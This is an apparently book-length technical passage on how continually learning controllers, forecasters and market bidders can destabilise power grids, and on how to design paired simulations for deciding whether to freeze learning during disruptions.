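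They also tested a regulator that lets the bank borrow more when prices fall and less when they rise. A moderate response cut price variation by a factor of ten. A weak or slow response had little effect, and a strong, fast one brought the variation back almost to its original level.

The two models give different results for banks that borrow more when risk rises (b above zero). Aymanns and Farmer found that this policy raised the limit on stable borrowing, whereas in the 2015 model the price goes almost directly from settled to runaway. This may be partly because the earlier paper plots stability against the risk setting α, and the same α corresponds to different leverage at different values of b. The general pattern is more trustworthy than any particular threshold.

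In the demand example, slowing the learning and slowing the price changes have the same effect on stability. If the forecaster retrains fully but the price moves only halfway toward the level the new forecast implies, the loop has the same factor of −0.1 at ε = −1.2. However, slow learning makes the forecast lag behind a sudden change in demand. If only the price changes are slowed, the forecast shows the change after one retraining, and a person or a protection system can respond to it while the price catches up.

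Mendler-Dünner and colleagues draw a related distinction between updating a model and deploying it, since only deployment changes the data. They found that deploying after every small update generally worked better when feedback was weak, and collecting more data between deployments worked better when feedback was strong. This can't be a general rule, because in the demand example at ε = −1.2, a forecaster that fits the data completely before each deployment diverges, while one that deploys after each of many small updates settles.

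### What carries over to physical infrastructure

Many quantities that a grid controller learns don't depend on its beliefs. If a generator's setting raises a district's voltage by 0.8 per unit, it does so whether the controller estimates 0.8 or 0.3. The controller's commands affect which readings it collects, but the best fit to accurate readings is still 0.8. Hardt proves a version of this for squared-error retraining, where a model may change how often each situation occurs without changing what the model learns. The proof requires every situation to keep occurring, so it doesn't cover a controller that always avoids heavy flows on a line.

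Performative feedback is more likely where people respond to predictions, as with electricity prices, or where a controller limits what its meters can record, as with rationed power. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe an example from traffic, in which predicting a quick trip attracts drivers to the route and so makes the prediction wrong. The arithmetic of the demand example applies to all of these cases, but the sign and strength of ε have to be measured in each.

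Size should also matter for controllers, as it does for the bank. A program that sets the price for a whole region can't treat the grid's demand as given, as a program for one building can. An engineer who tests a learning controller at one site and then installs it everywhere has changed ε, even though the software is the same. The effect of separate learners sharing that influence is a further question.

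Only part of the leverage cycle carries over to a grid controller. A controller that estimates how much the flow on a line varies, and keeps less spare capacity when recent flows have been calm, would be most exposed after a long quiet period, as the bank was. If a sudden change then made it restore that capacity quickly, the diverted power could disturb neighbouring lines and raise the measured variation there, much as the bank's sales did. But the bank's purchases also made prices rise more smoothly, while using up spare capacity doesn't make flows calmer. The quiet phase would therefore lack the feedback that keeps increasing the bank's borrowing, and there is no reason to expect regular cycles.

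The theory of performative prediction also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. A cascade violates this assumption because a line that tripped at 14:02 is still out at 14:30. Customers may also take hours to respond to a price, so a forecaster that retrains every five minutes would learn from a mixture of responses to several earlier forecasts. The condition ε < γ/β is still a useful warning about a retraining loop, but only a simulation of the joint state can show whether the loop settles during the event.

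In the leverage model's middle regime, cycles can continue indefinitely because a price can halve and recover, and the model leaves out bankruptcy. A similar oscillation would not be safe on a grid, because its first swing could trip a line and leave the learner with a different system to control.

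## Many controllers learning at once

When several controllers learn during the same event, each one's commands change the data the others learn from. Suppose two power stations can each raise a district's voltage by 0.8 for each unit increase in its setting, and each has a controller that tries to remove the whole shortfall. Either controller alone would do so with one command. When both act, they turn a shortfall of 0.02 into an excess of 0.02, and their next commands turn it back. With three such stations, each swing is twice as large as the last.

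Learning can solve this problem. Each of the two controllers divides the change in voltage by its own command, so it measures an influence of 1.6 instead of 0.8. Once both have learned this number, each removes half the shortfall and the swings stop. But 1.6 isn't a property of the grid. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two estimates, the first controller measures

0.8(1 + θ₁/θ₂)

When two controllers learn at once, the number each is trying to learn depends on what the other has learned. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) lists this moving target among the main difficulties for agents that trade in local energy markets. A reinforcement learner usually can't tell why its target moved. As *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems* explains, it detects other agents only through its rewards. A change in another learner may therefore look like a change in the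 grid.

The readings also don't determine how the controllers share the correction. Controllers with estimates of 1.6 and 1.6 remove the shortfall exactly, but so do controllers with estimates of 1 and 4, and further learning leaves either pair of estimates unchanged. With 1 and 4, the first station removes 80 percent of the shortfall. If a communications fault then cuts it off, the second station's next command removes only 20 percent, although the two stations together had removed all of it until then.

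The adaptation rate also affects how large the swings get. Suppose three stations start with estimates of 0.8 and update after every command. With η = 0.5, a shortfall of 0.01 becomes an excess of 0.02, and then the swings shrink. With η = 0.05, the swings grow for six commands and reach almost 0.09. Slow learning is more dangerous here because the three starting policies are unstable together, even though each is stable alone.

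Forecasters that retrain can have the same problem. In the earlier demand example, a single forecaster settles if its feedback ε is −0.6. If two such forecasters retrain together, their combined feedback is −1.2 and their errors grow. Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that a group of decision makers who predict the same outcome can go from stability to instability and then chaos if they don't update cautiously enough.

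### Cycles and chaos with two routes

Learning in games need not lead to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) traces this finding to a 1964 proof by Lloyd Shapley and shows that some cycles are stable under two standard models of learning. Players near such a cycle move toward it instead of toward an equilibrium.

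Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, analysed a crowd of drivers who repeatedly choose between two routes. The same mathematics would apply to home batteries that choose between two charging hours if the price of each hour rose in proportion to its load. Let N be the total demand and x the share on the first route. If the routes are identical, their costs are

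c₁ = Nx/2 and c₂ = N(1 − x)/2

After each round, every driver multiplies the probability of choosing a route by (1 − η) raised to the power of that route's cost, then rescales the two probabilities so that they add up to one. This rule, multiplicative weights update, is widely used in machine learning. It gives

x′ = x / [x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − 1/2))], where a = N·ln(1/(1 − η))

The equilibrium is an equal split. Near it, each round multiplies a small imbalance by 1 − a/4, so the split is stable up to a = 8. Above that, Chotibut and colleagues proved that almost every starting point leads to a two-step cycle. With η = 0.05, a reaches 8 at a demand of about 156. The values in the table follow from their formulas.

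| Demand N | Share on the first route in the long run | Average share | Cost relative to an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 200 | Alternates between 13% and 87% | 50% | 1.55 |
| 400 | Alternates between 0.6% and 99.4% | 50% | 1.98 |

All the drivers move away from the crowded route at once and crowd the other one. A daily average would show an equal split at every level of demand. A lower η raises the limit on demand but doesn't remove it.

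If the routes have different costs, high enough demand produces chaos, meaning that there are cycles of every length and infinitely many starting points whose runs repeatedly come very close together and separate again. The average share still equals the equilibrium share.

Whether agents that learn at the same time settle down can depend on the exact update rule. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) studies a game with two agents and two links. Each agent multiplies its probability of choosing a link by (1 − η)ᶜ, where η is the learning rate and c is the link's cost. With a very high learning rate, 1 − e⁻¹⁰, and identical starting probabilities, the agents end up in a two-step cycle. With unequal links and a still higher rate, their behavior can be chaotic. If they multiply by 1 − ηc instead, they converge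 in every game of this type, provided the multiplier stays positive. The two rules are nearly the same when η is small, but at a rate of 1 − e⁻¹⁰, a cost of 0.5 multiplies a probability by 0.007 under the first rule and by 0.5 under the second. A simulator that replaces the real update rule with a similar one could therefore remove an instability or create one.

Testing from one starting point may not be enough either. Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021), in *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, extended these results to a much larger class of learning rules and found games where a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist. Chotibut and colleagues assumed that cost depends only on congestion. Metaxas and Sapsis (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Learning in Population Games under Extreme Events*, added a rare disaster on one route and a shared belief about its risk. After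 each round, this belief moves a fixed fraction of the way toward the newest risk signal. They also found settings where a stable equilibrium and chaos coexist, so a shock could move the crowd from one to the other without any change in the rules.

Damage to a network can also change which learners affect one another. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) compares two games with the same payoff tables, one where players influence each other in a ring and one where they do so in pairs. Each game has a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random. Under minimal assumptions, no learning rule can be stable at both equilibria. This result concerns two specially built games, but it is a reason to repeat a stability test after each simulated line trip.

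*Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017), which found chaos in games with two players and two moves, acknowledges that real players may not learn the way the algorithms it studies do. This objection is weaker for software controllers, because engineers can inspect their update rules.

### Learning bidders in electricity markets

*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) simulated four generators that simultaneously learned to bid, to test whether they would tacitly collude by keeping prices high without any agreement. The market had seven connection points and ran for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 settings. Demand, costs and line limits stayed fixed within a setting, so every change over time came from the bidding and the learning.

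The team chose the three most informative settings and forced one generator to bid for immediate profit. In the two settings with low demand, some or all of the other generators retaliated by lowering their bids, which reduced the deviating generator's profit, and later returned to their earlier bids. In the third, with medium demand, they did not retaliate. The team then retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits. Their normal bids didn't fall consistently, but the retaliation disappeared. Much of the high pricing therefore came from the grid's limits, while the retaliation depended on memory, the weight on future profits or both.

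A frozen policy without memory might reproduce these generators' ordinary bids but miss their response to a shock. If storm damage made one generator change its bids, the others might retaliate in the same way, although the experiment didn't test this. The agents didn't communicate when bidding, but the training algorithm could use joint information about the market, which real competitors would be less likely to share. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou describe their results as an alarm bell rather than a conclusion.

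Simultaneous learning can also lower prices. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) describes a larger simulated market with 39 connection points, where prices and profits fluctuated strongly for about the first 200 training episodes while falling toward more competitive levels. An engineer who started a simulated disruption with untrained bidders would confuse this adjustment with the effects of the disruption.

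Learners that coordinate can reduce stress on a power grid. *Optimization without Future Compromises?* (2025) tested consumers who chose when to use power over 12 hours and shared the objective of flattening total demand. Combining reinforcement learning with coordination among the consumers lowered the highest peak by 13.8 kilowatts compared with another coordination method. The drivers in the routing game had no shared objective and no way to coordinate, so having both probably matters more than the number of learners.

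### Why controllers change together

Controllers may change at the same time because they receive the same signal, run the same model, or are connected through the grid. Telling these causes apart requires a comparison run for each.

| Cause | How to represent it | How to remove it for comparison | What averaging hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common signal | Draw one price, forecast or false reading per step and send it to every controller | Give each controller an independent draw from the same distribution | Peaks, because shared movements don't cancel |
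| Common model or vendor update | Give controllers the same parameters and replace them at the same moment | Use different snapshots or stagger the updates | Whether the controllers are identical or varied |
| Physical coupling | Pass every command through the grid equations before the next readings | Hold each controller's surroundings at recorded values | Which line or district carries the stress |

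In the routing game, stability depends on whether the controllers are identical. If every driver chooses the first route with a probability of 0.5, the equal split is stable up to a demand of 156 at η = 0.05. If half of them choose it with a probability of 0.1 and the other half with 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but drivers respond more weakly to a small change in cost, and the same algebra gives a limit of about 433. A simulation with one average driver would not show this difference.

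Exact copies can also sustain a cycle that would otherwise end. In the game with two agents and identical links, any difference between the agents grows until they settle on different links and the congestion disappears. The cycle lasts only if they start with exactly the same probabilities. None of the sources reviewed here documents a vendor update that synchronized controllers on a real grid, so the case for this cause relies on the mathematics and on the fact that vendors sell the same software to many customers.

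Seredyński and Tsaousoglou tested part of the physical coupling by running every setting with and without line limits. Prices were modestly above competitive levels without the limits and much higher with them. This comparison isolates the effect of congestion, but the generators still influence one another through the market price without the limits.

Physical coupling in a grid can also cause harm that isn't visible in total demand. If controllers raise demand by 30 megawatts in one district and lower it by 30 in the next, total demand stays the same, but the line between the districts may carry 30 megawatts more.

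### One million consumers and a shared price

The clearest example of a common signal is a model of flexible electricity use. Krause, Börries and Bornholdt (2013), in *Econophysics of adaptive power markets*, simulated one million consumers who all receive the same price P, which averages 1. Each has a highest acceptable price p, and at each step:

- If P is at or below p, the consumer buys one unit of power. A random value between 0 and p then replaces p, because the consumer's need has been met.
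- If P is above p, the consumer buys nothing. With a probability of 0.001, a random value between p and 1 replaces p, because the need is growing.

Over ten million steps, demand averaged 979 units, or about one consumer in a thousand. The cheapest 0.14 percent of steps accounted for 16 percent of all demand, averaging about 114 times the overall mean. During a long period without very low prices, many consumers' thresholds rise, but they don't buy. A price lower than any recent one then leads many of them to buy at once.

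The shared price causes these peaks. If each consumer had an independent price series with the same statistics, each would buy as often as before, and average demand would still be 979. But because the purchases would be independent, the standard deviation of total demand would be about 31, and a step with even 1,200 purchases would be extremely rare. A model of the average consumer would give the same result in both cases.

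When Krause and colleagues reduced the standard deviation of independent prices from 1/6 to 1/20, the swings in demand were very similar because the thresholds adjusted to the narrower range. Demand at a given price could also vary more than tenfold, depending on whether a lower price had recently satisfied many of the consumers.

However, the model is weak evidence about learning controllers. The thresholds change by a random rule, with no reward or prediction error, so a consumer never gets better at buying. Krause and colleagues also fixed the prices in advance, so even a hundredfold peak has no effect on the next price. The consumers therefore synchronize without a closed feedback loop. Adding feedback could help or hurt. A price that rose as soon as consumers began to buy might limit the peak, but one that rose a step later would be too late to prevent it.

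The peaks are also larger relative to average demand because the model leaves out demand that consumers can't move. If flexible use made up a tenth of average demand, a hundredfold peak in flexible use would raise total demand to about eleven times its average. With a 0.001 chance of a rising threshold, each consumer buys about once in a thousand steps. If a step is an hour, that is about every six weeks, which is too rare for most household uses. But when Krause and colleagues raised this chance to 0.01, the highest peaks were still almost a hundred times the average.

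### Bidders that learn before the test

*Extreme prices in electricity balancing markets from an approach of statistical physics* (Mureddu and Meyer-Ortmanns, 2016) uses agents that learn to model the Italian balancing market, in which the grid operator buys last-minute changes in generation to match supply with demand. Each conventional generator has a score for each of 50 markups on its production cost, and it picks markups with higher scores more often. After each market session, an accepted bid adds its profit to the score of the markup used, while old scores fade. Each generator's success depends on the others' bids, so they all learn from one another.

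The generators trained on 3,000 slightly different states of the grid. Mureddu and Meyer-Ortmanns then froze the scores and measured prices in another 1,000 states. As they raised the share of wind and solar power from 24 to 60 percent of demand, median costs hardly changed, but the share of cases with daily costs above 3 million euros rose from roughly 4 to 5 percent. The number of days on which the market had to supply more than 10 gigawatt-hours rose by about half. Most of the expensive days already occurred at the 24 percent share, so the added wind and solar power accounts only for the increases. Changes in demand caused the largest fluctuations.

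Unlike the consumer model, this model has learning and interaction, but the learning ends before the test begins, so the model can't show whether bidders would make a price spike worse by learning from it. Running the same 1,000 states in sequence, once with frozen scores and once with updates after each session, would give an amplification ratio. If each update took one 15-minute market period, the original training would represent 31 days of trading, while a four-hour disruption would allow only 16 updates. Trained bidders might change little in that time unless a few very profitable sessions dominated their scores.

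### Learning between a grid and a water utility

Disruptions also spread from one kind of infrastructure to another. In *Analyzing Power Grid, ICT, and Market Without Domain Knowledge*, Veith, Balduin and colleagues (2020) proposed joining simulations of a grid, its communications network and a market, and letting learning attackers and a learning defender act on all three. Neither side would know that the other existed. They suggest that households could, for example, shift their demand together to cause a voltage problem, then share the payments that generators receive for fixing it. The paper describes a plan and reports no experiments.

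In a constructed example, a grid is short of 10 megawatts. Every half hour, it asks a water utility, whose pumps use 20 megawatts, to reduce their load. The grid's controller learns what share of its last request the utility delivered, and divides 10 by that share to set the next request. The water controller learns how large requests are. Its tanks can tolerate an average reduction of 8 megawatts, so the share it delivers of the next request is 8 divided by the last request. Earlier requests were for 10 megawatts.

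| Time | Grid requests (MW) | Share the utility delivers | Reduction (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:30 | 10.0 | 80% | 8 |
| 15:00 | 12.5 | 80% | 10 |
| 15:30 | 12.5 | 64% | 8 |
| 16:00 | 15.6 | 64% | 10 |
| 16:30 | 15.6 | 51% | 8 |
| 17:00 | 19.5 | 51% | 10 |
| 17:30 | 19.5 | 41% | 8 |

Each controller works well if the other stays fixed. If the utility always delivers 80 percent, the grid settles on requests of 12.5 megawatts and gets the 10 megawatts it needs. If the grid always requests 10 megawatts, the utility settles on delivering 80 percent and protects its tanks. When both learn, the grid keeps raising its requests and the utility keeps discounting them. Slower learning would only delay this escalation, because no pair of settings satisfies both goals.

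The reduction stays between 8 and 10 megawatts, so operators who monitor only that number see nothing wrong. This is parameter drift across two organisations. Suppose the water utility's engineers notice at 17:45 that their controller is delivering less than half of each request, and restore its snapshot from 14:30. At 18:00 the grid requests 24.4 megawatts, the restored controller delivers 80 percent of that, and the pumps lose 19.5 of their 20 megawatts. If a power station takes its cooling water from the same network, it may have to reduce its output, which would worsen the original shortage.

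Restoring the grid's controller alone would also fail, because the utility would deliver only 41 percent of a 10-megawatt request. Restoring both controllers at once would bring back the 8-megawatt reduction seen at 14:30, but the requests would start rising again unless someone also stopped at least one controller from learning.

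## Designing the simulation and deciding whether to freeze learning

Operators facing the water-pump problem would want to know in advance whether to let both controllers keep learning, restore older versions or stop all updates. A simulation can compare these options by repeating the same disruption and changing only which option is used.

### A paired experiment

Every run starts from the same joint state, saved just before the first line trips, and meets the same storm. The runs differ only in how the controller may change:

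- With a frozen policy, the parameters and memory in service at the start stay fixed.
- With free learning, the real update rule runs on its usual schedule or trigger.
- With limited learning, the same rule runs, but the parameters can move only a set distance from their starting values.
- With gated retraining, a new version enters service only if it passes the utility's actual test, after the actual delays.

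Some controllers need extra runs. If the controller has a memory, one run should stop the updates but let the memory keep changing, as it would if the training program were switched off. If the learner explores, another run should let it explore without learning. Otherwise, the engineer could blame learning for poor performance caused by trying unusual actions.

Runs that are meant to face the same storm need separate sequences of random numbers for the weather, the faults, customer demand and the learner. If these share one sequence, a learner that explores uses up some of the numbers and shifts every later draw, so a different line can fail even when every run starts from the same seed. Labelling each draw by component and time is safer still, because the draw for line 7 at 14:35 is then the same in every run.

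Two checks can catch mistakes before the real comparison. With an adaptation rate of zero and no memory or exploration, the learning run should match the frozen run exactly. Two learning runs with the same settings should also match. If they differ, the software could account for up to that much of any effect measured later.

The engineer then repeats the experiment with different settings:

| Setting | Range to try |
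|---|---|
| Adaptation rate | From zero to full replacement of the old estimate |
| Coupling | From one learning controller to all of them, with weak and strong effects on one another |
| Corruption | From no bad readings to more than half, mostly during the storm |
| Timing of updates | Before the line trips, between the trip and the sensor fault, during the fault, and after each recovery |

The simulation needs to vary these settings together. A slow adaptation rate protects against a short sensor fault but not a long one, so an engineer who tested only short faults would choose too low a rate. The best rate for a single learner may also be dangerous when every substation runs the same software.

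The log should record the true state of the grid and the readings the learner received. It should also record the command the policy proposed, the command that passed any safety check, and the command the equipment carried out. For each update, it should include the data used, the test scores, the times the update started and took effect, and a full copy of the learner state.

The engineer can use these copies to find the update that caused a bad outcome. Suppose a learning run ends badly after updates at 14:30, 15:30 and 16:30. The engineer restarts it just after each update with learning switched off. If the runs restarted after 14:30 and 15:30 end well and the one restarted after 16:30 ends badly, the 16:30 update is the likely cause. The earlier updates may also have contributed, because they affected the data used for that one.

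### Measuring amplification

A single amplification ratio can hide rare disasters. In an invented example, the frozen policy loses 10 units in 99 percent of events and 1,000 in the other 1 percent, while the learner loses 5 in 98 percent of events and 1,000 in the other 2 percent. The amplification ratio is 0.5 for the median loss, which falls from 10 to 5, but 1.25 for the mean loss, which rises from 19.9 to 24.9.

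With these probabilities, the learner has a lower mean cost than the frozen policy if a disaster costs less than 500 units, and a higher one if it costs more. The cost of a disaster may be the least certain number in the study, because many grid simulators stop when the grid collapses and don't model how long restoration takes.

Pairing the runs also shows whether the two policies fail in the same events. Both columns below fit the example:

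| Outcome | Failures overlap | Failures never overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both lose 1,000 | 1% of events | 0% |
| Only the frozen policy loses 1,000 | 0% | 1% |
| Only the learner loses 1,000 | 1% | 2% |
| Neither loses 1,000 | 98% | 97% |

If the learning policy fails in every disruption where the frozen policy fails, learning prevents no disasters and adds some. If the two policies never fail in the same disruption, learning prevents every disaster that the frozen policy would have caused, but causes twice as many others. In the second case, an operator who could tell early enough which policy would fail could avoid all the disasters by switching policies. The means and medians are the same in both columns, so only the paired results show whether this is possible.

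Averaging the ratio over events is misleading too. The average is about 1.5 if failures overlap and 2.5 if they don't, because a single event in which the loss rises from 10 to 1,000 has a ratio of 100. The ratio is also undefined for any event in which the frozen policy loses nothing. It is better to report the ratio of mean losses, the median, the share of events that pass a damaging limit, and a table like the one above.

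Studying rare disasters also requires many runs. If failures overlap, a study of 100 events has a 37 percent chance of including no event in which the learner does worse. The engineer needs about 1,570 paired events for the difference in mean loss to be twice its standard error, or about 4,660 events per policy if each policy is tested on separate random events.

### Running a learner inside a grid simulator

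Several research tools already let agents learn inside a simulated grid. They differ in the order in which agents act, and that order can create or hide an instability.

*Adversarial Resilience Learning* (Fischer, Memmen and colleagues, 2018) describes a demonstrator in which an attacking agent tries to push a power grid's voltages out of the normal range and a defending agent tries to keep them within it. The agents take turns, and the simulator recalculates the grid between turns. After each step, the learning algorithm changes the weights of the agent that just acted. A single configuration file specifies the grid, the agents and the logs, so other researchers can repeat an experiment.

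In the reported run, the attacker controlled the transformers' voltage settings and the defender controlled the generators and loads. After almost 2,000 steps, the attacker had raised the mean voltage above 1.05. Both agents were still earning rewards, because the program scored each one just after its own action. Fischer and colleagues suggest that the order of actions may explain part of the outcome, since the defender always responded to the attacker. Reversing the order in the same experiment would test this.

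Having controllers act in turn can also hide a conflict between them. In the earlier example, two power stations swing the voltage back and forth because both respond to the same reading. If they took turns, the first would remove the shortfall and leave nothing for the second to correct. A simulator should therefore use the order and delays of the real controllers. The demonstrator also calculates only settled power flows, so it can't represent the swings that follow a line trip.

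Veith and colleagues proposed simulating a grid, a market and a communications network together, and software now exists to do this. *ANALYSE* (Wolgast, Nieße and colleagues, 2023) combines palaestrAI, which trains and tests the agents, with mosaik, which lets separate simulators exchange data and keeps their clocks aligned. Each simulator in this set-up advances at its own fixed interval, but since version 3.0 mosaik has also let one simulator's output trigger another's next step. This suits retraining that starts when performance falls.

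The controller and the grid each take the other's output as input, so the engineer must decide whether a command affects the grid in the same step or the next one. Suppose a controller would normally remove a voltage shortfall of 0.02 with one command. If each command takes effect one step late, the shortfall becomes 0.02, 0, −0.02, −0.02, 0 and 0.02 in successive steps, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. A learning controller could also pair each voltage change with the wrong command. If the delay were an accident of the software, these problems would look like faults in the controller.

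palaestrAI reads each experiment from a run file that lists the agents, simulators and phases. In the example by Wolgast and colleagues, one phase trains the agents and another tests them. An engineer who wants learning to continue during a disruption would probably have to run the disruption as a training phase. The power-flow program in this package also leaves out fast swings. The team chose a simplified market because solving a full optimization problem at every step would take too long when training needs thousands or millions of steps.

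Wolgast and colleagues' claim that the same run file gives the same result on any installation is worth checking. Simulations in the electricity-market simulator ASSUME have been repeatable by default since March 2026, but ASSUME's *Release Notes* warn that exact repetition is not guaranteed on all hardware and software, especially with learning strategies that use the PyTorch library. When a learner is close to instability, tiny numerical differences can lead to different outcomes.

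mosaik reached version 3.7.1 in October 2026. Version 3.5 added the ability to pause and resume a simulation, and version 3.7 can log every call between mosaik and the simulators, which helps to verify the order of execution. The package page for palaestrAI's *A Training Ground for Autonomous Agents* lists version 3.5.3. Pausing a run is not the same as copying it, however, and a paired experiment needs several copies of one joint state. Each simulator holds its own state, so the engineer may have to write code to save and restore it. Another option is to rerun the period before the event each time with the same seeds, which works only if the software repeats exactly.

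HELICS, which began in a US Department of Energy programme, also links separate simulators and exchanges data between them as time advances. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience of Networked Microgrids using Vertical Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Mukherjee, Hossain and colleagues, 2022) used it to connect learning agents to GridLAB-D, a simulator of local distribution grids. The study simulated three linked microgrids, which are small networks with their own power sources, during attacks on the controllers of those sources. All the agents act on the current readings, the simulator applies their actions together, and the program stores the results. The agents then update at set steps. Unlike the other two set-ups, this one simulates how the grid changes over time.

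At some updates, a coordinator also averages the agents' critics, the networks that estimate how good each action is. Mukherjee and colleagues found that this averaging could make training unstable after a promising start. They addressed this by using two critics per agent for the first half of training and one for the second half. A simulator that reproduced the agents' own updates but not the averaging schedule would not have shown this instability.

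The team plotted training results for three random seeds, which is too few to measure rare failures. The reward would also be hard to calculate in service, because it penalises any action before the attack begins and scores voltages only afterwards. An agent that kept learning in a real emergency would have to estimate when the attack started.

HELICS is still under development, and ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded a change to the HELICS code on 15 August 2026. Setting up a co-simulation can be slow. In *Multi-Entity Simulation with CoSim Toolbox*, Hardy, Pelton and colleagues (2026) list installing the tools, managing the data and writing compatible models among the difficulties, and offer software to make all three easier.

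### Computing cost and proprietary update rules

A full set of experiments could take years of computing. Five adaptation rates, three levels of coupling, four levels of corruption and four update times make 240 combinations. With 1,570 events per combination, free learning alone requires about 377,000 runs. If each event includes two updates and each update takes 25 minutes to train, as in the restoration study by ul Abdeen and colleagues, one machine would need about 36 years.

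The frozen policy needs far fewer runs because the adaptation rate and update timing don't affect it. An engineer can also reduce the number of runs by trying every combination of these settings on a few events, then studying only the worst ones in detail. Simulating severe storms more often than they occur helps too. If 2 percent of storms are severe, the engineer could make half the simulated storms severe, then give their average loss a weight of 2 percent and the average loss in mild storms a weight of 98 percent. The sample still needs plenty of mild storms, because a learner may fail in events that a frozen policy handles easily.

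A vendor's secrecy can be a bigger obstacle than cost, since a utility can't simulate an update rule it doesn't have. The vendor could run the learner on its own computers and exchange only readings and commands with the utility's simulator. The co-simulation framework mosaik, for example, can connect to a program that is already running. The vendor's program would need to follow the simulated clock and let the utility save, restore and seed the learner so that every run can start from the same state.

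If the vendor refuses, the utility can test several substitute update rules. Closely matching results would be encouraging but not conclusive, because similar rules can behave very differently, as the routing games showed. The utility could instead require a limit on how far the vendor's commands may change during an event, and simulate the worst commands within that limit. This would probably exaggerate the danger, but the result wouldn't depend on guessing how the vendor's program learns.

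### How NASA tested a learning flight controller

In 2006, NASA tested a modified F-15 whose controller kept learning in flight. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces, and neural networks learned corrections to its commands. The networks had dead zones and limits on their weights, two of the remedies for parameter drift described earlier. They ran on a single computer with no backup, so the engineers worried most that a fault would push a control surface hard in one direction and hold it there.

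*Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test* (Larson, Burken and colleagues, 2009) describes a three-stage software check. The team ran the same test inputs through the original design, then through the translated code on an ordinary computer, and finally through the flight hardware connected to a simulator. The results from the flight hardware could not match exactly because the aircraft's data link rounded the numbers, so the team set an acceptable tolerance.

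The first safety monitor tested switched from the learning controller back to the conventional one when the aircraft exceeded a set limit. In a simulated pitch fault, it switched at 6 g, or six times the force of gravity, but the aircraft was already moving so fast that the force peaked at about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll fault, the sideways force never reached the limit, so the monitor didn't switch controllers.

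The team therefore added a "floating limiter", which monitored how fast the networks' commands changed. It let commands change quickly within a window that drifted slowly to follow them. If a command stayed at the edge of the window, the limiter restricted its rate and stopped the networks from learning. If this lasted more than 0.1 to 0.25 seconds, depending on the axis, the aircraft returned to its conventional controller. In the simulated pitch fault, the peak force fell to about 2.3 g.

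To test the effect of timing, the engineers repeated each simulated manoeuvre with the fault half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre required 40 runs. They normally flew a test only if the predicted loads stayed below 80 percent of the design limit. A grid engineer could vary the timing of a bad update or sensor fault during a simulated storm in the same way.

This approach validates the update rule, its limits and the fallback together, since nobody could approve each change to the weights in flight. But the engineers created the failures themselves and set the limiter's window separately for each type and size of failure, an advantage that a grid controller would lack. They also had a conventional controller that could still fly the aircraft, whereas a grid's ordinary controls may be poorly suited to a grid that has lost several lines.

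The flights tested the same failures with learning off and on, which is rare. Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, report ratings from two pilots, where lower is better. The table gives the ratings for following a turning aircraft after the flight computer locked one tail surface, either at its normal position for steady flight or a few degrees away. Pilot B's ratings are for pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose.

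| Pilot and position of the surface | Large corrections, learning off → on | Fine tracking, off → on | Tendency to oscillate, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, normal | 5 → 3 | 4 → 4 | 2 → 3 |
| A, 4 degrees away | 5 → 4 | 4 → 5 | 4 → 4 |
| B, normal | 4 → 3 | 4 → between 3 and 5 | 2 → 5 |
| B, 2 degrees away | 2 → 5 | 2.5 → 6 | 2 → 4 |

Learning often helped with large corrections but made oscillation worse in three of the four cases. Learning also took time. In formation flight with the surface locked at its normal position, Pilot A noticed a clear improvement after about 30 seconds, when the recorded weights also changed a lot.

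The flights couldn't match conditions as closely as paired simulations can. With learning off, Pilot A's ratings for flying in formation with the same failure were 6 and 5 on one flight but 3 and 3 on the next, a bigger difference than most of the effects of learning. The pilots also flew each failure first without learning and then with it, so practice may have improved the later ratings. A simulation avoids both problems, but it must be shown to represent the real system. Larson and colleagues fed recorded pilot inputs into their simulator and compared the results with one of the flights. The aircraft's movement matched well, and so did the networks' corrections, except for small ones in yaw.

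### The argument for freezing

The argument for stopping all updates during a disruption has three premises:

1. Emergency data are unreliable.
2. Nobody can validate an update in time.
3. The frozen policy's behaviour is known.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that updating is likely to do more harm than keeping a policy that no longer suits the grid.

Knowing that emergency data is unreliable isn't enough to decide whether to freeze learning. In the earlier grid example, a controller assumed that a generator's influence on the voltage was 0.8. Suppose the true influence changes and a stuck meter records some readings as zero. The table compares a policy frozen at 0.8 with a learner whose estimate has settled, ignoring random variation in that estimate.

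| True influence after the event | What one command does to a shortfall under the frozen policy | Share of bad readings above which freezing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, unchanged | Removes it | Any |
| 0.5 | Leaves 38% | 27% |
| 0.2 | Leaves 75% | 43% |
| 1.8 | Turns it into an excess 125% as large | 56% |

In the last case, the frozen policy's swings keep growing, while the learner remains stable until half its readings are bad. The more the grid has changed, the worse the data must be to justify freezing. During the French lockdown, the change was large but the data were good, and updating clearly helped. During a cascade, an operator may not know how much the grid has changed or how bad the data are, but a simulation can show which combinations are dangerous.

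If a new version of the controller fails in 1 percent of events, 300 test events have a 95 percent chance of revealing at least one failure. At one second per event, a single processor could run them in five minutes, so computing time does not always prevent validation. Choosing the events is harder, because nobody may know which lines are out or which readings are false, and passing 300 tests on the wrong grid is weak evidence that the new version will work on the real one. If the controller updates every few seconds, there is no time even for these tests, so the engineer has to validate the update rule and its limits beforehand, as NASA did.

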